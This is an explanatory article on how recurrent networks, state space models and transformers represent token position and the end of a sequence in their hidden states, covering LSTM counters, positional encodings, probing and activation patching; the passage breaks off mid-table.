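# How sequence models encode position and the end of a sequence in their hidden states

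## What are hidden states, and what would it mean for them to encode position or an ending?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and it comes from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. At each step the network takes the text so far as input and assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, one token joins the end of the text, and the cycle starts again with a text that is one token longer. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, express this procedure as a factorisation:

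$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick the next token, always takes the one with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a different text on every run.

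This loop has no built-in way to stop, so developers usually add an end-of-sequence (EOS) token to the vocabulary. They append it to their training texts, and the software that runs the finished model stops generating when the token appears. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trace this practice to language researchers of the late 1990s, who argued that a probabilistic model of sequences needs to assign a probability to the sequence ending.

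Training gives the EOS token no privileges. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, points out that it enters training as yet another token, with no loss term or incentive of its own, so whatever a model learns about stopping is a by-product of learning to predict the next token. Under greedy decoding, the stopping rule itself is simple arithmetic. Write $z_{t,v}$ for the score of token $v$ at step $t$. The EOS margin is

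$$m_t = z_{t,\mathrm{EOS}}-\max_{v\neq \mathrm{EOS}} z_{t,v}$$

and the model stops at the first step where $m_t$ is positive. The margin records when stopping happens. To explain why it turns positive at that step, and not ten steps earlier, one has to look at the numbers behind the scores.

### The hidden state in three architectures

A hidden state is the vector of activations (internal numerical values) that a model holds at one step of a sequence and uses to compute its next output. The last step of that computation is usually little more than a matrix multiplication, $z_t=W_yh_t$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $z_t$ contains the output scores. Information about the ending can therefore affect the scores only through $h_t$. How it gets into $h_t$ depends on the architecture.

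A recurrent network keeps one hidden state and updates it as each token $x_t$ arrives:

$$h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$$

The network applies the same function $F$ at every step. Earlier tokens affect the output only through $h_{t-1}$, a vector that has the same size whether the network has processed ten tokens or ten thousand. In Dräger's experiments it has 128 entries.

A linear state space model is a recurrent network with an especially plain update:

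$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+W_xx_t$$

Here $A$ and $W_x$ are matrices the model learns in training. Starting from a state of zero and applying the update repeatedly gives $h_t=W_xx_t+AW_xx_{t-1}+A^2W_xx_{t-2}+\dots$. An input from seven steps ago has been multiplied by $A$ seven times, which is how such a model can register time. If $A$ rotates a pair of coordinates by a fixed angle, as the blocks in Dräger's state space models do (with some rescaling), the angle advances at each step like the hand of a clock. Larger models of this family, such as Mamba, stack many layers and put nonlinear steps between them.

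The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works differently. It keeps a separate vector for every token position, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out normalisation, as

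$$h'_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $\ell$ now numbers the layers and not the steps. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, acts on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. A causal mask blocks access to later tokens. Attention in its basic form, without the mask, is blind to order, since shuffling the input merely shuffles the output in the same way. Designers therefore usually supply position separately, for instance by adding a vector that depends on the position to each token's embedding.

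A recurrent network has to keep track of time in its hidden state. In Dräger's set-up, the network receives no further input after reading its instructions, so its hidden state at that point already determines the step at which it will output EOS. A transformer can instead look back at the earlier tokens at every step and recompute how far along it is.

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small recurrent networks and transformers on a counting task. The network receives up to 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token, after which it has to produce the same number of response tokens, followed by EOS. When the demonstration and response tokens were of different types, the recurrent networks developed a single count that rose before the trigger and fell after it, with zero marking the end. The transformers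 treated each demonstration token as plus one and each response token as minus one, and summed the whole history again at every step. To test for this, Grant and colleagues replaced the newest position's vector after the first layer with one from another sequence. A network that stores its count in that vector should continue from the new count, whereas one that recounts should carry on as before. Transformers without any positional signal carried on as before. Those with one could partly rely on position, unless filler tokens in the training data broke the link between position and number.

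These transformers had only two layers, though, and a deeper one could store a total at one position and read it at a later one. So although transformers can recount, we can't infer that large ones hold no running estimate of their progress.

### Position, remaining length and permission to stop

Saying that a model "tracks length" can mean any of several things. Suppose each word in the sentence "She sings every day in the kitchen" is one token, there is no full stop, and EOS follows "kitchen".

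| Latest token | Elapsed position | Remaining count | Could the sentence end here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 6 | no |
| sings | 2 | 5 | yes |
| every | 3 | 4 | no |
| day | 4 | 3 | yes |
| in | 5 | 2 | no |
| the | 6 | 1 | no |
| kitchen | 7 | 0 | yes |

Elapsed position is the number of tokens already read or written. Remaining count is the number still to come before the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Some researchers also count the EOS token, which makes every remaining count one higher. The last column depends on grammar and sense, so its value switches back and forth, while elapsed position rises by one and remaining count falls by one with each token.

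Elapsed position has a definite value at every step because it counts tokens already produced. When the model samples its output, the remaining count is not yet determined, because after "sings" the same model might stop at once or go on for a paragraph. A hidden state can therefore hold at best an expectation of the remaining count. It is also easy to confuse the two quantities in an experiment. If every text in a dataset has 50 tokens, the remaining count is always 50 minus the elapsed position, so any method that finds one also finds the other. Distinguishing them requires texts of varying length.

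Whether a sequence may end at a given point can also differ from whether the model ends it there. Newman and colleagues trained recurrent networks on strings of nested brackets, which may end whenever every open bracket has been closed. All the training strings were long, so EOS never appeared at the many earlier points where a string could have ended. The networks' EOS scores didn't show whether their hidden states distinguished those points. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states identified them without error at lengths seen in training, and with at least 90% accuracy on strings about ten times longer.

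### Present, readable and used

That classifier is a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier that researchers fit to hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. To estimate the remaining count, the probe computes $\hat r_t=w\cdot h_t+b$. Researchers collect hidden states from many finished texts, fit $w$ and $b$ to the known counts, and measure the error on texts not used in the fitting.

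Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and it needs no labels. Plotting the vectors along the top two or three directions makes it possible to view a space with hundreds of dimensions. Barez and colleagues trace the use of PCA on recurrent networks back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman followed a small network's hidden states through a sentence word by word. In such a plot of one of Grant and colleagues' networks, the states move step by step along a line during the demonstration, shift sideways at the trigger, and then move step by step back along a parallel line, which looks very much like counting up and down. But a plot omits the remaining directions, and it cannot show whether the network's output depends on the pattern.

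That requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change a hidden state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. In activation patching, a common version, they run the model on two inputs and copy all or part of a hidden state from one run into the other. Suppose they copy the part thought to encode the number of remaining tokens from a state with three tokens left into a run with nine left. If that part determines when the model stops, the model should produce EOS six tokens early.

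The word "encode" tends to obscure differences in what the methods can establish. Information is *present* in a hidden state if different values of it always go with different states. By this standard, nearly everything is present. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a transformer's hidden state at the last token is injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors, and that this remains true under training. The prompt's length is therefore present even if the model doesn't use it. But information can be present and still be hard to extract. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), exactly one input fits the full set of hidden states, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

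Information is *readable* if a simple procedure, such as a linear probe, can recover it. This is a much stronger property, but a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects individual words, which correlate with category. Something similar could easily happen with length. The phrase "in conclusion" tends to appear near the end of essays, so a probe that responded to such phrases would predict a low remaining count quite well even if the model kept no count.

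Finally, information is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of information that is readable but not used. The hidden state is a single number $Z$, either 0 or 1, and the model computes two scores from it, $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score is $-2$ or $-1$, which reveals $Z$ exactly, but the first score is always higher, so the greedy choice never changes. If $Z$ carries information about the ending and the second score is that of EOS, this information reaches the output scores, but the model never stops under greedy decoding. Whether a model uses information can therefore depend on how it is run. Under sampling, $Z$ would matter, because the chance of stopping at that step would be about 12% when $Z=0$ and 27% when $Z=1$.

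Plots of activity can also mislead in trained networks. Grant and colleagues picked out two units in a 20-unit recurrent network whose activity closely followed the count. When they transplanted both units' values from one sequence into another, the network behaved as the new count required in only 39.9% of trials, and its errors showed no consistent pattern. Swapping values along one learned direction in the whole state of a network of the same size succeeded in 82.6% of trials. The two units were therefore at most part of what the network used to count. Negative results need care too, because if behaviour survives the removal of some information, the model may have a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

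### What goes wrong when stopping fails

Models sometimes end their answers too soon. By 2020 researchers had seen this repeatedly in machine translation and in artificial tasks whose correct outputs were longer than any in training. One would expect this error from a model whose EOS score depends on position in the sequence, because it would stop where training texts ended, whether or not its answer was complete.

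The opposite failure is an answer that never ends. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines a non-terminating sequence as one in which EOS never appears, so that its length is infinite. This can happen with greedy decoding. If a recurrent network returns to exactly the same hidden state with the same next input, it will repeat the same steps forever, and if the EOS margin was negative throughout the loop, it will stay negative. Operators guard against this by capping the number of tokens, so the user sees an answer that breaks off at the limit. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how much of an answer remained, but they had to exclude every answer that hit the cap because it had no true remaining count. Their probes therefore cannot show what the hidden states look like when a model fails to stop.

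Newman and colleagues' recurrent networks closed brackets perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but made many mistakes on strings ten times longer. Networks trained without the EOS token made far fewer. The test scored only the choice of bracket, not the stopping point, so in that task learning to predict the end had made the networks worse at closing brackets in long strings.

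## How do recurrent networks keep track of position?

To close brackets correctly, a recurrent network must keep some form of count of how many are still open. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has a component well suited to counting. LSTMs were the usual choice for language tasks until transformers replaced them, and much of the early evidence about position in hidden states comes from LSTMs.

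### A counter made of gates

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step: a memory cell $c_t$, which stores information, and an output vector $h_t$, which the rest of the network reads. (Many papers reserve "hidden state" for $h_t$. Here it covers both.) The update is

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have entries between 0 and 1, and the candidate $\tilde c_t$ has entries between −1 and 1. The network computes all four from the current token and $h_{t-1}$.

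Take a single entry of the cell and suppose that both $f_t$ and $i_t$ equal 1. The update becomes $c_t=c_{t-1}+\tilde c_t$, which is a running total. What the total means depends on the candidate and on the starting value:

| Token | Open brackets (start 0, +1 or −1) | Elapsed position (start 0, always +1) | Remaining count (start 6, always −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 4 |
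| ) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ( | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An LSTM keeps its running total unchanged when the input gate is 0 and the forget gate is 1, and resets it when both gates are 0. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) worked out these settings in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. They argue that training can find them fairly easily because the gates only have to go to the ends of their range.

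In a trained network the gates come close to 1 without reaching it, and even a small shortfall limits how high the cell can count. If the forget gate is 0.99 and each token adds 1, the cell holds about 63 after 100 tokens and can never exceed 100. With a forget gate of 0.9, the limit is 10. A mismatch between counting up and counting down also builds up. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 per symbol but falls by only 0.98. After 100 steps up and 100 steps down, the cell holds 1 instead of 0, so it reaches 0 about one symbol late.

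The $\tanh$ in the second equation limits how much of the count the output can show. It maps 0 to 0, 1 to 0.76 and 3 to 0.995, and makes 10 and 11 practically indistinguishable. A cell that counts in steps of 1 therefore stores the full count, but its output mainly shows whether the count has reached zero, which is what matters for a countdown to the end of a sequence.

### Why bounded states count less well

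The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM with no separate memory cell. Its update is

$$h_t=z_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\odot\tilde h_t$$

with $z_t$ between 0 and 1 and the candidate $\tilde h_t$ between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, so it can't leave the range from −1 to 1, and the network can only add something by erasing part of what was there. With $z_t=0.9$ and a candidate of 1, the state goes through 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and 0.344. The steps keep shrinking, and by the fiftieth token the next one is only about 0.0005.

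The plain recurrent network has a similar limit because it puts the sum through $\tanh$ at every step. A unit that computes $\tanh(h_{t-1}+0.1)$ climbs to about 0.61 and stays there. At finite precision, a bounded range has a limited number of distinguishable values. Weiss and colleagues conclude that GRUs and plain $\tanh$ networks can count up to a limit encountered in training but not indefinitely. Replacing $\tanh$ with a function that leaves positive numbers unbounded lets the network count in principle, but such networks are hard to train.

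To test this, Weiss and colleagues trained ten-dimensional networks to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, written $a^nb^n$, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to $n=256$. Beyond that it began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one b too many, as one would expect from a drifting counter. The GRU made this mistake from $n=39$, well inside its training range.

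In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used strings of brackets, where the count can go up and down many times. They trained networks of three hidden units on strings of at most 50 characters and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. A string passed only if the network predicted the set of permitted next characters correctly at every position. Over ten runs, the median pass rate on the longer strings was 100% for LSTMs, 84.38% for GRUs and 7.19% for plain networks. An LSTM with a single hidden unit could also learn the task. All three architectures failed when two kinds of brackets had to nest properly. That task requires remembering which kind of bracket was opened last, which a count doesn't contain.

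It is less certain how much of the GRU's weakness comes from its averaging update. In *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018), Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini plotted the states of two-unit networks that had learned $a^nb^n$ from strings with $n$ up to 10. An LSTM's cell moved by about 0.4 for every $a$ and back by the same amount for every $b$, while the GRU's steps shrank as the arithmetic above predicts. This LSTM's gates could also read its memory cell, and in two of 20 runs such networks were still correct at $n=100{,}000$. The best ordinary LSTM was correct only up to $n=32$, compared with $n=40$ for the best GRU, though LSTMs did better on average. An unbounded total makes long counts possible, but training still has to find the right settings. When Fun and colleagues gave the GRU separate gates for keeping and adding, so that it no longer had to erase in order to add, it performed about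 as well as before.

### Counters in networks trained on text

A network can't succeed on these artificial languages without counting. It was more surprising when researchers found similar units in networks trained on ordinary text, which doesn't require counting. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One cell jumped to a high value at the start of each line and then decayed slowly, character by character, until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or brackets. One of them stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although errors were backpropagated through only 100 characters during training.

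Karpathy and colleagues also found cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, which they described as nearly perfect integrators. But a gate that stays at 0.9 loses a tenth of the stored total at every step, so a cell can meet this threshold and still count poorly. Their evidence for the line counter is a plot of its activity, and they did not change the cell's value to see whether the line break moved. When lines have similar lengths, a cell like this could equally be tracking how many characters have passed or how many are left.

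In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016), Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret studied how translation systems end their sentences. In these systems, one LSTM, the encoder, reads the source sentence and another, the decoder, writes the translation. Shi and his colleagues found units that count up while the system reads and count down while it writes. This mechanism is plausible because the encoder passes its final memory to the decoder, so the decoder can count down from the total built up during reading.

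Shi, Knight and Yuret identified these units with a linear regression from activations to the number of words processed. Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, applied the method to a simpler task, in which an LSTM read 300 words and then had to name the middle one. A regression on its whole cell state predicted the current time step with an $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The best two single units reached 0.919 and 0.901. In the test sequence they plotted, both units rose steadily until the target word and then dropped to almost zero, as one would expect of a counter that signals when to store a word. However, every sequence had the same length and the target was always in the same place, so the regression would fit equally well whether the units counted the words read or the words left before the target.

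Finding a length counter in a translation system also doesn't mean that the system assigns sensible probabilities to every ending. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) identifies two reasons translation systems give a high probability to empty translations. The first is label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. This lowers the probability of each word in a full translation, and the reductions multiply over the length of the sentence, whereas an empty translation consists of a single EOS token. The second is that the same EOS token ends sentences of every length. It is so frequent in training that it keeps some probability even at the first step, where it almost never belongs.

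### Writing the length into the memory cell

The countdown in the table above needs a starting value. In 2016 Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, supplied one directly. Their system wrote headlines from the first sentence of a news article. In an ordinary system of this kind the decoder's memory cell starts with the encoder's final contents. Kikuchi and colleagues replaced them with

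$$c_0=b\times \text{length}$$

where $b$ is a vector the network learns in training and *length* is the desired length in bytes (roughly, characters). During training they used the true length of each headline. Afterwards the user could choose any number, and the network received it only once, before the first word. They picked the memory cell because an LSTM can learn to subtract a fixed amount from it whenever it writes a word.

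The system controlled length quite precisely. For a story about bird flu in Turkey and a requested length of 30 bytes, the best candidate headlines in its search were all between 28 and 32 bytes long, while those of an ordinary system ranged from 32 to 57. The length-controlled system also planned ahead to some degree, writing a different sentence for the shorter length instead of truncating the longer one. At 30 bytes it wrote "two cases of bird flu in turkey", and at 50 it wrote that two people had tested positive.

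This is stronger evidence than a regression, because changing the number in memory changes the length of the output for the same article. A value stored in an LSTM's cell can therefore control when the network stops. But Kikuchi and colleagues built and trained the network to use this value, so their result doesn't show whether an ordinary LSTM stops in the same way. They also didn't check whether the stored value falls with every word. They built a second version that receives the remaining length as an input at each step, so it doesn't need to keep track of it. This version also controlled length well, so good length control doesn't by itself imply an internal countdown.

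### What newer recurrent models can and cannot count

LSTMs are slow to train because each gate depends on the previous output, which forces the computer to process a text one token after another. Mamba and other recent designs avoid this by computing the gates from the current input alone. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$h_t=A(x_t)\odot h_{t-1}+B(x_t)$$

which looks much like the LSTM's cell update. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that such a layer can count in the same way, with $A=1$ and $B$ equal to +1 or −1.

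They also proved that it cannot tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, although this sounds easier. Flipping the sign of the state at every 1 would work, but that requires a gate of −1, and the gates in Mamba and similar models are never negative. On a long run of identical tokens, the output of such a model approaches a fixed value, so eventually it can't distinguish even positions from odd ones. A running total contains the answer, but it is very hard for the layers that read a large total to determine whether it is odd or even.

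According to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), overcoming this limit requires both negative multipliers and gates that respond to the input. A fixed rotation, like the clock hand in Dräger's state space models, advances at every token, so it can't count only the 1s. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) adds layers with input-dependent rotations to Mamba and proves that the combination can count in cycles of any length. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) shows that the impossibility also depends on how the computer stores numbers. It holds for floating-point numbers but fails for unsigned integers, for which the paper constructs a counterexample.

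What a model can represent and what it learns are different matters. When Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on counting tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols, it was perfect at those lengths but did worse than transformers on strings of 51 to 100. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, went further and tested models trained at length 128 on strings 16 times as long. They compared Mamba-2 with Gated DeltaNet, which erases the old value stored under a key before writing a new one, and with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM that some of them had helped to develop. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

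| Model | $a^nb^n$, length 128 | $a^nb^n$, length 2,048 | Majority, length 2,048 | Odd or even, length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, input-only gates | 100 | 89.2 | 76.3 | 0.3 |
| xLSTM, half its layers fully recurrent | 100 | 83.4 | 74.2 | 100 |
| Mamba-2 | 100 | 24.1 | 36.6 | 1.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 82.0 | 26.8 | 0.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative multipliers allowed | 100 | 98.3 | 31.7 | 47.2 |

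Hartl and colleagues blame Mamba-2's result on its gates, which a single quantity controls, much as in the GRU. Their formulas support this. When Mamba-2 writes with strength $i$, it multiplies the old state by $e^{-ai}$, where $a$ is a learned number that can't be negative. With $i=1$ and $a=0.01$, the total levels off at about 100 however long the string is. Only $a=0$ would give a perfect counter, but then the model could never clear its memory. Slow decay might do little harm at length 128 but ruin the count at 2,048. Their explanation for Gated DeltaNet is less convincing. They expected its overwriting to interfere with counting, and it did poorly on the majority task, which also requires counting. But the version with negative multipliers had the best score of all on long $a^nb^n$ strings.

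No recurrent model with a fixed number of bits can count indefinitely. A cell that stores a 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones to about 16.8 million, after which adding 1 no longer changes the number. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, common in language models, the limit is 256. Theorists therefore often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to store a count. Under that assumption, *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) shows that nonlinear recurrent networks can simulate machines with several counters. Under the same assumption, *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) shows that simple state space models can count past events and compare the totals.

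Many recent language models have mostly recurrent layers with a few attention layers in between. Hartl and colleagues trained language models with 21 recurrent layers and three attention layers that had no added position signal. Those attention layers could get information about position only from the causal mask and the recurrent layers.

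## How does position get into a transformer's hidden states?

Designers can give a transformer position information by adding a vector to each token at the input or by changing how attention compares two tokens. Attention layers without either method, like those in the mostly recurrent models just described, can still get position information from the causal mask.

### Vectors added at the input

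The oldest method gives every position $j$ its own vector $p_j$ and adds it to the embedding $e_j$ of the token there. The residual stream then starts out as $h_j=e_j+p_j$. The original transformer of 2017 filled this vector with pairs of entries, one pair for each of many frequencies $\omega_k$:

$$\big(\sin(\omega_k j),\ \cos(\omega_k j)\big)$$

Each pair of entries in a position's vector behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 60,000. The fast hands distinguish neighbouring positions but soon repeat, so the slow hands are needed to distinguish distant ones. Moving $k$ tokens along turns each hand by an angle that doesn't depend on the starting position, so a single matrix can convert the vector for any position into the one for $k$ tokens later.

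Attention scores a pair of tokens by transforming their vectors with learned matrices and taking the dot product. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) expand this product for the vectors $e_t+p_t$ and $e_i+p_i$, where $e$ encodes the word and $p$ its position. The result has four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. An attention head can therefore respond to a particular word, a particular position, or a mixture of the two.

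GPT-2 learns its position vectors during training. Its table has 1,024 rows, so the model has no vector for position 1,025. Neighbouring rows resemble each other, though nothing requires them to. Adam Scherlis in 2022 and Adam Yedidia in 2023 found that the rows form a kind of helix. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo found the same shape deeper in the network. They averaged GPT-2's hidden states at each position over 128 passages from books and over the middle layers, kept six PCA directions, and saw an orderly pattern in all 15 pairs.

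It is less clear why training produces this shape. Cirrincione (2026) proves in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* that the best possible table gives every position a different vector if different words tend to appear at different positions, word order matters to the task, and the attention weights don't erase the difference. But vectors can all differ without forming a helix. We also can't learn much from the plot alone about how GPT-2 uses position, because many kinds of ordered data look like curves under PCA.

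### Rotating queries and keys

Llama, Qwen, Mistral and many other language models use rotary encoding instead. Each attention head computes three vectors from a token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, and the value is what the head passes on. Rotary encoding turns the query and the key by angles proportional to their positions before taking the product. For a pair of coordinates,

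$$(R^{t\theta}q_t)\cdot(R^{i\theta}k_i)=q_t^{\top}R^{(i-t)\theta}k_i$$

where $R^{t\theta}$ is a rotation by the angle $t\theta$. With $\theta=0.1$ radians, a query at position 50 turns by 5 radians and a key at position 47 by 4.7. At positions 1,050 and 1,047 the angles are 105 and 104.7. The difference is 0.3 both times, so the same query and key get the same score. Real heads apply this to many pairs of coordinates, each with its own $\theta$.

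The rotation is not applied to the values or the residual stream. In principle, then, a rotary model encodes how far apart two tokens are but not how far either is from the start. The same is true of ALiBi, which subtracts from each attention score a penalty that grows with distance, and of the relative bias in Google's T5, which adds a learned number to the score for each range of distances.

### The causal mask alone

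Cirrincione proves that a transformer without any positional signal ignores order if every token can attend to every other, as in BERT and similar models that fill in gaps in a text. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to itself and the nine before it. Shuffling the tokens therefore changes which tokens each one can attend to.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained gap-filling and causal models with and without positional encodings and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The gap-filling model failed without encodings, with a perplexity of 147.18 against 4.06 with learned position vectors. A causal model with 1.3 billion parameters did almost as well without encodings (13.10) as with learned position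 vectors (13.05), though ALiBi, another way of encoding position, did better at 12.51.

Kazemnejad and colleagues show how a single layer can compute the position. Suppose every prompt begins with a special marker token. One coordinate of the embedding is 1 for the marker and 0 for everything else. An attention head gives equal weight to all the tokens it can see and averages this coordinate. At position $t$ it sees $t$ tokens, so its output is

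$$\frac{1}{t}(1+0+\dots+0)=\frac{1}{t}$$

and the MLP that follows can convert $1/t$ into $t$.

The signal fades quickly, however. The head outputs 0.1 at position 10 and 0.0909 at position 11, a difference of about 0.009. Between positions 1,000 and 1,001, the difference is about 0.000001. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.001 are almost eight times as far apart as that, and both outputs round to the same value.

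This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models without position encodings on small reasoning and copying tasks, the attention patterns were closer to those of models with T5's relative bias than to those of models with absolute position vectors. Without encodings, the output of a single causal layer also doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens, because the layer averages over them as a set. Capturing their order takes a second layer, whose inputs already depend on the tokens before them.

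### Position without a marker

*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if there is no marker and attention is uniform, the average output over many texts is the same at every position. The spread of the outputs still shrinks with position, because averaging $t$ independent vectors whose entries have variance $s^2$ gives a vector whose entries have variance $s^2/t$. A typical entry is half as large at position 4 as at position 1, and a tenth as large at position 100.

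Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, derived this effect for causal networks with random weights. Attention in these networks is almost uniform, so each token roughly averages over itself and the tokens before it, and the variance of that average shrinks as the number of tokens grows. The signal survives layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard size, because the residual connection first adds the average to the token's own embedding. The embedding doesn't shrink, so the proportions of the mixture still depend on position. In a BERT-style network, every token averages over the whole text, so the variance is the same at every position.

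Chi and colleagues then fed random vectors into untrained, frozen transformers and trained a probe, a small nonlinear network, to predict each vector's position in a sequence of 512. Always predicting the middle would give an average error of 128 positions. The probe's error was lower, and it fell further as they added transformer layers. Position can therefore be readable from an untrained network, which is a reason for caution when a probe finds it in a trained one.

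In a trained model, Chi and colleagues found the predicted shrinkage in the lowest layer but not in the higher ones. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) offers another account, based on the similarity between the averages at different positions. The averages at positions 10 and 11 have ten tokens in common, so they point in nearly the same direction. With uniform attention and independent vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions $s$ and $t$, with $s < t$, is $\sqrt{s/t}$. That gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, 0.71 for 10 and 20, and 0.32 for 10 and 100. This signal also fades at later positions, where neighboring averages are almost identical in direction. The similarity between positions 1,000 and 1,001 is 0.9995.

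To test this, Zuo and colleagues trained small transformers without position encodings on tasks such as addition and reversing a string of digits. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. For the raw embeddings this was about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer it rose to between 80% and 95%, depending on the task, and it stayed above 75% in all later layers. If variance carries the position signal, the lengths of the vectors should fall steadily, but they were much less orderly after training, and in one example the last layer reversed their order. The inputs had at most 22 tokens, so these results don't show how well similarity would work in a long text. The two accounts are closely related, since both effects come from averaging over more and more tokens.

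Haviv and colleagues probed the hidden states of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, again using a small nonlinear network, to predict a token's exact position among 1,024. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer but became informative within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as a probe of a model with learned position vectors. It was more precise near the start of a text, as expected from the arithmetic above. Much of the position information disappeared in the last few layers, whether or not the model had position encodings.

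They also tested whether the model needs this information by shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model is sensitive to order, but it could be relying on which words are neighbours without using any token's absolute position.

### Splitting a hidden state into position and content

A probe can find position without showing how much of the hidden state it takes up. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measure this by taking averages. They write the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ as

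$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all hidden states. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left of the hidden state after subtracting $\mu$, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$. For example, take two texts with two positions each, and suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 and then 3 in the first text, and 5 and then 9 in the second. The overall mean is 4.5 and the means at the two positions are 3 and 6, so the position parts are −1.5 and +1.5.

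Song and Zhong applied this to several models, using 6,400 text samples. The table gives their averages over all layers for web text. "Relative size" compares the largest singular value of the position parts with that of the hidden states after subtracting $\mu$.

| Model | Encoding | Relative size of position part | Dimensions it occupies | Cosine similarity with context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
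| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 0.84 | about 11 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | about 10 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 0.14 | about 9 | 0.19 |

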